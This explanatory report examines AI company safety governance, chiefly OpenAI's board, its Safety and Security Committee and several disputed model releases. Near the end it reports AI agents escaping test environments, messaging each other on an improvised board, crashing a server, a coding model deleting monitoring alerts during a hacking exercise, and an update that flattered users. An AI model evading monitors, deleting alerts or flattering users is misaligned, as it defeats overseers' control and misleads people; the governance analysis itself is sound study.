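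AI developers' safety frameworks depend on similar promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key part of these frameworks is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises to take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines commitment more strictly, requiring that going back on it be impossible or costly. By that standard, a promise that the chief executive can drop at no cost is only a statement of intent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that means to put safety first can't credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, because its shareholders may press it to cut corners.

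A rule that nobody can break can't be adjusted when circumstances change. If new tests in the second week of a four-week halt show that Heron's monitoring works, it would be sensible to end the halt early. Economists found the same problem with fixed rules for inflation, and many countries instead gave the decision to independent central banks with a set goal. Economists have also studied letting the government overrule its central banker, with a penalty large enough that it does so only in extreme cases. For an AI developer, this would mean keeping the chief executive's override but attaching a penalty to its use.

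### A simple model of an override

The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- **D** is the total cost to the company of the halt that the committee recommends.
- **H** is the expected harm that the halt would avoid.
- **λ** (lambda) is the share of that harm that the chief executive takes into account.
- **k** is what it costs the chief executive to attempt an override, for example in resignations and bad press.
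- **q** is the chance that the board reverses the override before the launch does any damage.

If an override succeeds, the chief executive avoids the delay cost D but accepts harm that they value at λH, so the gain is D − λH. It succeeds with probability 1 − q. The chief executive pays k either way. The expected gain from trying is therefore

(1 − q)(D − λH) − k

and the chief executive leaves the halt alone as long as this is not above zero. Rearranged, the halt holds while

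D ≤ λH + k/(1 − q).

Suppose the halt would avoid $100 million of expected harm, the chief executive counts half of it, an override costs $20 million to attempt, and the board reverses one override in five. The chief executive will then accept a halt as long as the delay costs no more than 50 + 20/0.8 = $75 million. If delay costs $10 million a week, that allows a halt of up to 7.5 weeks. If it costs $50 million a week, the limit falls to 1.5 weeks, even though the model is just as dangerous.

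If the company's losses count as much as the public's, the halt is worthwhile as long as its cost stays below $100 million. Some of the lost revenue may go to a competitor, which could justify an even longer halt. The table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Limit on the cost of the halt | Longest halt at $10m a week | Longest halt at $50m a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75m | 7.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
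| The board reverses four overrides in five (q = 0.8) | $150m | 15 weeks | 3 weeks |
| The chief executive counts all the harm (λ = 1) | $125m | 12.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| The chief executive thinks the harm is only $20m | $35m | 3.5 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| An attempt costs nothing (k = 0) | $50m | 5 weeks | 1 week |

A stronger board can make halts last too long. If the board reverses four overrides in five, the chief executive will accept a halt that costs up to $150 million to avoid $100 million of harm. A chief executive who already counts all the harm will also wait too long to override, because the cost of attempting an override adds to their own caution. An executive who honestly believes the committee has exaggerated the danger will act much like one who doesn't care about the danger.

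If the chief executive loses nothing by attempting an override, they will try to override any halt that costs more than $50 million, whether the board reverses one override in five or four in five. The board's power still stops some launches, and at four in five it stops most of them, but it deters attempts only if reversal is certain. OpenAI's clause letting leadership decide without its advisory group sets no formal penalty for an override, so any deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as the risk that staff resign.

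In the model, a chief executive may also break a promise that was sincere. Suppose that delay costs $10 million a week and the chief executive agrees to a seven-week halt. The total of $70 million is within the limit. Two weeks later, a rival releases a similar model and the cost rises to $18 million a week. The remaining five weeks now cost $90 million, so the chief executive overrides the halt, even though finishing it would still avoid $100 million of harm. A committee that expected this might have asked for four weeks at the start, regardless of how long it thought the monitoring should take.

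Real companies can't estimate these numbers with any confidence, least of all the expected harm. The committee and the chief executive may disagree about the expected harm by a factor of ten, and they can't use the formula to determine who is right.

### What governance researchers propose

Most of the proposals would leave the chief executive in charge but make overrides harder to hide or more expensive.

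Schuett wants AI developers to set up internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board. Non-executive directors usually work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. An auditor could attend the meetings about Heron, interview the testers and tell the directors that the chief executive had launched against advice, which would make a reversal more likely. Engineers could also take their concerns to the auditors if their manager ignored them. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow things down, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors.

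*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors could examine, including escalation paths and the controls on overrides. These checks need fairly few resources because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, and once a year may be enough. If the company released a model without a required sign-off, the auditors could carry out a special review in about six to eight weeks. By then the model would have been in use for weeks, so the review could discourage later overrides but not prevent this one. Gomez and colleagues also warn that good procedures can hide bad practice. The credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it left known security flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them.

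Internal audit is one part of the three lines of defence, a system common in banking. In Schuett's version for AI companies, the first line is the research and product teams, who build the model and manage its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second, which helps those teams and challenges their work. Internal auditors are the third line and check the other two. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation used the system, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is about auditing alone, such as a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units. This is weak support for relying on the three lines to stop a dangerous launch, especially as they mainly supply information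 and needn't include anyone with a veto.

A committee with legally binding decisions would limit the chief executive more directly, but Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal committee's decisions binding. The company could instead sign a contract that requires it to follow an outside body's decisions, though it could still override the body by breaking the contract and paying the penalty. The contract could also let the board of directors overrule the outside body, but only with as large a majority as that body had. If eight of ten outside members voted against releasing Heron, 80% of the directors would have to vote to release it.

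Schuett, Reuel and Carlier found only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a trust funded several years in advance, which makes it harder for the company to cut the board's budget over an unwelcome ruling. The researchers expect many companies to refuse to let a committee make binding decisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an independent board make the final decisions about using a model inside the company, but recognizes that others might overrule or disband the board.

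Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with steps a company could take by itself. It would record each important decision before acting on it, including any warning and the name of anyone who overrode that warning. The public would see a summary, but the names of the people who objected would stay confidential. The company would also report how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone had ever used or tested its power to stop a model. This would make an override riskier for the person who ordered it, without slowing any release. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the record is of little use if it has no consequences, so they would later add a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a model, and then a law.

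The case for outside oversight is that a company's internal arrangements can fail all at once. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a developer's internal safety governance breaks down or key people leave, no outside mechanism takes over. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls for clearly defined promises that the public can verify, which would at least make a breakdown easier to spot. A permit system would go further. In the United States, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test a new pesticide before selling it. The manufacturer's chief executive cannot overrule a refusal.

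## OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

At OpenAI, only the directors can overrule the chief executive. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and chooses its board. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the foundation's own board, can halt a release. No public evidence shows that it has ever reversed a launch Sam Altman had ordered. An earlier board tried to fire him, a much more drastic step.

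### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit's board ran the whole organisation at the time. Investors had no vote on who led it, but they pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

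The board wasn't trying to stop a model when it fired Altman, so this was not a case of an executive overriding a safety halt. An outside law firm reviewed the firing for the new board and concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about safety. Altman gave a similar account in 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he had not been trying to deceive the board (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

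The board's trust in the chief executive is hard to separate from safety here, though, because directors don't test models themselves. If the chief executive says a model's monitoring is ready, they have to decide whether to believe it. A board that no longer believes its chief executive can't oversee safety very well, whatever caused the loss of trust.

Altman said on a podcast that the directors could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider also reported his testimony that the outgoing directors had formally fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. The board therefore followed its own rules even when it reversed its decision.

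Employees' threats to resign can deter an executive from overruling a safety committee, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees used them to support Sam Altman after the board fired him as chief executive. The episode doesn't show that directors are unable to stop a release, because staff would probably not revolt over a four-week delay to one model. But if a chief executive refused to accept a halt, the directors' last resort would be to fire that person, and Altman was reinstated within days.

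### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The board created the SSC on May 28, 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led research on controlling future AI systems, had just left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.

The first version of the committee was a weak check. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. If it had reviewed a launch that Altman had approved over the objection of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), he would have been judging his own decision alongside people who worked for him.

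That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 the SSC became an independent board committee with no executives. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and the full board would share the authority to delay a launch until the leaders had dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee had already reviewed the tests for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

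At this point OpenAI could still have revoked the board's power, since nobody outside the company had the right to insist on it. That changed because OpenAI wanted to restructure.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, both supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. They negotiated with OpenAI for about a year and agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. Under that plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

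The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, although it owned only about 26% of the company when the deal closed. It has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell the business.

The terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments. Under both, the SSC can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, if Heron passes every test in OpenAI's framework but the SSC thinks the tests missed something, the committee can still stop the release without showing that anyone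 broke a rule.

California's memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right could matter more than the power to halt, which works only if the committee notices a launch and objects in time. With an approval right, Heron would wait until the committee said yes. OpenAI sent the contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval or what happens if the committee doesn't answer.

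The memorandum treats these as powers the SSC already had under a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The settlement made them harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

The SSC's authority over training is less clear. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure either state names is halting a release. The committee could argue that its oversight role or its approval right lets it stop a training run. The company could reply that this goes further than stopping a release. The wording matters because OpenAI's worst known incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, involved models the company had not yet released.

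### What directors may consider

When the company's directors and the members of the SSC deal with safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

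If holding Heron back costs shareholders $10 million a week, the rule OpenAI promised its regulators it would follow requires directors to give that loss no weight. In most companies, a director who ignored such a loss would risk a lawsuit from shareholders.

But the mission is broad enough to support a launch as well as a halt. A director could sincerely argue that Heron will speed up medical research, or that OpenAI can't make AI go well for humanity if it runs out of money. The rule forbids directors from arguing for a launch just because investors would otherwise lose money, but they can still argue that those losses would leave OpenAI with no influence.

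The rule also applies to decisions by the company's board and the SSC. When Altman accepts a model's residual risk under the Preparedness Framework, he acts as chief executive, and the memorandum doesn't clearly extend the rule to that decision. If the same question came before the board, he would have to follow the rule as a director.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The foundation's board has eleven members, nine of whom are also voting members of the company's board. The table's information on business ties comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics that includes the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

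| Foundation director | Company board | Named to the SSC | Business ties the coalition lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | May 2024, until September | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | May 2024, until September | Invests in OpenAI partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | May 2024 | Runs Quora, a major customer through its Poe service |
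| Nicole Seligman | Yes | May 2024 | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | June 2024 | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | No record | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No record | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | No record | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | No record | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | September 2024, as chair | None |
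| Paul Christiano | Observer | September 2026 | Joined after the coalition's list |

The settlement is designed to keep Kolter off the company's board. He can attend all board meetings and receives everything the directors regularly receive, but he owes no duty to the company's investors.

The foundation also had to add at least one more such director within a year. It appointed Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback. He is a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will stay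 out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the new board member thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk substantially if it rose to the challenge.

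*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, called the appointment the "bare minimum". That was true in numbers, since two directors out of eleven can't win a vote on their own. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", though she thought the settlement gave stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals.

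One advantage of the overlap is that the foundation's directors know what is going on in the business. The overlap is also less of a problem on the SSC, where two of the five publicly named members sit only on the foundation's board. But the SSC is still a committee of the full board, and California's memorandum doesn't protect its members from replacement or give Kolter a fixed term as chair. The nine directors who sit on both boards could presumably choose a more agreeable committee, and OpenAI would have to warn the attorney general only if it materially changed the committee's authority.

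### Two formal requests for delay

The SSC has delayed releases. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC has any effect on releases. It also suggests that releases wait for the SSC's final review in practice, because otherwise a request for more data wouldn't have delayed anything. Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG cannot hold up a release this way.

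Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what concerns, and the public doesn't know. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait that let a competitor take the lead. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

When the settlement came out, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this. An open disagreement between the SSC and Altman over a valuable model would be a better test, but none is public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the September 2026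 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own choice.

### The coalition's report

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct against the settlement point by point. It rated the company compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. It found possible breaches of three other terms: the rule that directors consider only the mission, the promise to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

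The coalition's evidence on the mission rule is mostly the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. These look like bad decisions, but people who care only about safety can also misread a warning. The decisions don't show that any director put profit ahead of the mission, or that the directors even knew about them.

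The complaint about resources is stronger. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had no chief executive when the coalition wrote. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

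If the SSC has no staff of its own, it has to rely on tests, summaries and explanations from the people whose work it is reviewing. The foundation's directors could probably fix this themselves, because under California's memorandum, the foundation's board decides if the foundation and the company disagree about what support the foundation reasonably needs.

The coalition concedes that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board meets a narrow definition of independence. But it objects that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The settlement lets the board decide whether such ties compromise a director's judgment.

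Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general appear to have answered the report publicly. Christiano's appointment settled one of the report's complaints, that the foundation still had only one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The coalition also asked OpenAI to explain, in the first annual mission report required by the settlement, how it defines "safety and security" and when the SSC has used its powers.

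### What the committee hears and how fast it can act

Kolter's right to information depends mainly on what the company's board receives. If management tells the board that the SAG objected to a launch, Kolter must be told too, but the memorandum doesn't separately require anyone to tell him if the board isn't told. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the SSC on tests for "major" releases and to send it regular reports. Those promises should cover a new flagship model, but a modest update that turns out to be dangerous might never reach the SSC.

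By May 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board during training. Some employees noticed this but didn't understand its significance. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about it or about earlier escapes from the company's test environments. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation.

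Staff can try to reach the committee directly, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the SSC would regularly meet representatives of the safety and security teams. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, among others. They wrote that the committee held "oversight responsibility" for safety. People who have already lost their jobs can write public letters more freely than current employees, who need a quieter way to raise a concern about an imminent launch.

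The memorandum sets no deadline for the SSC to review a model and does not require the company to wait a certain number of days before launching. This may not matter for a planned release if the approval right works as Kolter's testimony suggests, because the committee can then take the time it needs.

It matters much more in an emergency. California's lawyers say the Hugging Face attack lasted roughly two and a half days. A committee of part-time directors could hardly have met, understood what was happening and ordered a stop in that time, and OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Engineers and automatic alarms have to stop an incident like that. The SSC can at most insist beforehand that the alarms work, and refuse to let testing resume until they do.

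### Who could enforce the terms

If the SSC ordered the company to hold Heron back and Altman released it anyway, the foundation could sue the company for breaking their contract or remove its directors. But the foundation's board would presumably have to make that decision, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company, so they would be deciding whether to sue a company they govern or remove themselves.

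The attorneys general are better placed. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California and OpenAI agreed to take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and doesn't require OpenAI to report a dispute over a halt. Senior executives must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. If nobody spoke up sooner, the state might not learn that Altman had ignored the committee until Heron had been in use for weeks.

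A private citizen has much less chance, because the memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general. Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims.

When the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved the restructuring, both said they would watch OpenAI. Delaware's Kathy Jennings added that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in remarks that Not For Private Gain quoted at the time. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. On November 16, Bonta sued both the company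 and the foundation.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state sued under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, so the case does not, at least on its face, test the SSC's power to stop a model. But the state's willingness to sue makes the settlement more credible, since a chief executive thinking of ignoring the committee now has a recent example of what California might do.

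OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's special shares and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. The foundation's board can give up those shares. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The state could use that time to go to court, but it has no power to refuse the change itself.

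## OpenAI releases with skipped, rushed or disputed reviews

At least four times between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI's staff, directors or critics complained that a model had reached users without a proper review. No public evidence from these episodes shows that Sam Altman overrode a committee's recommendation to delay a launch. The problem usually arose before anyone was in a position to recommend a delay.

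### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft told the UK government that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in further products. They reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested an early version of GPT-4 through Bing on some users in India, who didn't know what they were talking to. It did so without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead. If so, the decision was Microsoft's and Altman didn't overrule anyone. A joint board can't do much about a partner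 that already has the model and ignores the rules.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors that the test had gone ahead without approval. That winter he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one of them. A false report of approval can do as much damage as an override, because directors who believe that reviewers have cleared a feature have no reason to ask about it.

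Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the joint board had to review the model at all. Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer at the time, said in a sworn video deposition shown in court during the Musk trial in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4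 Turbo. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No". According to The Verge's report on the deposition, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had fired Altman, gave similar testimony.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman then released the model without a safety review, but AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that Murati had the board review it anyway. Her account is probably better evidence, because she was there and testified under oath, while Molo was describing what he hoped to prove. When Molo put his version to Schizer, a governance expert, Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct. But as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained, Schizer's job was to say what the facts would mean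 if Molo proved them, not to decide whether they were true.

Murati told the court that Altman had made her job harder and that her criticism of him was "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she also accused him of telling different people opposite things. Altman denied trying to deceive the board, and the case ended without a finding against him on this point.

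If Murati's account is right, the joint board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo only because one executive checked what another had told her. Had she not checked, the board would have made no recommendation, so there would have been no override to record. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework six weeks after announcing the model. Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles disputes over whether a model needs a review, so a chief executive could no longer rely on a supposed ruling from the lawyers. Altman could still use his separate power to decide without the group, but he would have to do so openly.

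### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which can process speech and images as well as text, was the first big launch after OpenAI adopted its 2023 framework. Under that framework, OpenAI could release the model only if it scored "medium" or lower on each of four kinds of severe risk.

OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and staff had to fit the safety tests in before it. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, which published its article that July, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

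An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the team had finished its evaluations in one week, which this person thought was enough, and had the full support of top executives. According to the same person, the team had held rehearsals and booked human testers in advance so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and had warned the SAG to expect little time to study the results.

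In April the same team member had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already examined. The plan was sensible because OpenAI could have stopped the newer version without cancelling the event, which would have made a halt easier to accept. But it could only help if a week was long enough to find the problem, since a rushed test that misses a dangerous ability gives the same result as a thorough test of a safe model.

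It is unclear whether the hurry caused a wrong decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's own assessment, published in August, about three months after the launch, rated persuasion "medium". That was the highest rating at which the company's framework allowed release, so by OpenAI's own assessment the release complied.

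OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the team member recalled people saying afterwards that they shouldn't do it that way again. The promise doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. Automation may speed up the tests, but the SAG's members still need time to read and debate the results.

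### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model endorsed bad ideas and sometimes encouraged people's anger or impulsive plans. Altman admitted within two days that the model had become too sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The relevant checks concerned the model's behaviour, not whether it could help build a weapon. OpenAI normally ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to a new version to see whether anything seemed wrong, and gave it to a small share of users to compare their reactions. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery.

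In a post on May 2, OpenAI said it had chosen to go with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and now thought this had been "the wrong call". The post doesn't name the person who decided. Of these episodes, this is the closest to an override, but it falls short of one because the testers do not seem to have formally asked for a halt.

The expert testers' impressions deserved more weight than a simple vote count would give them. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery, so users approved of the model partly because it flattered them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Two of the sources of evidence that reassured OpenAI therefore shared a bias that the expert testers may not have had.

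OpenAI then changed its rules. It said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the numbers looked good, and would test for flattery before releases. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. OpenAI could withdraw the update fairly easily because it still had the old version. A company can learn from such mistakes after release when a chatbot is merely irritating, but that approach is too dangerous for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

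### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required.

The dispute was about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. A model that is good at hacking could do this more easily from inside the company, where it may have access to valuable systems. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 rules with its reading of them in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Long-range autonomy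 is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Is long-range autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High in cybersecurity | Require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | No mention of it |
| Framework, the risk behind that rule | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that escapes its restrictions could undermine control of all other risks | Yes |
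| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any main category | Yes |
| Safety report, February 2026 | The safeguards are needed when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Yes |

The framework already contained the phrase "in conjunction with" next to the rule, in its description of the danger the rule was meant to prevent. But the rule itself contains no such condition. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity rule would also add little to the separate entry on long-range autonomy, which already covers models with both abilities. The plain reading favours the Midas Project, though not overwhelmingly.

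OpenAI conceded in the safety report that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler take the same view in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's later account of the dispute.

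Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the result (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The SAG therefore seems to have supported the release, in which case giving it a veto would not have changed the outcome.

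The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. In one of OpenAI's own hacking exercises, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of long, multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that when told to attempt sabotage, the model was much better at it than earlier models, but that it seldom acted deceptively.

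OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It lacked proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also couldn't properly measure the model's long-range autonomy, but took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the rule would have required the safeguards on either side's reading.

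As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and it thought the results suggested a low tendency to misbehave. But the system checked the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would need to.

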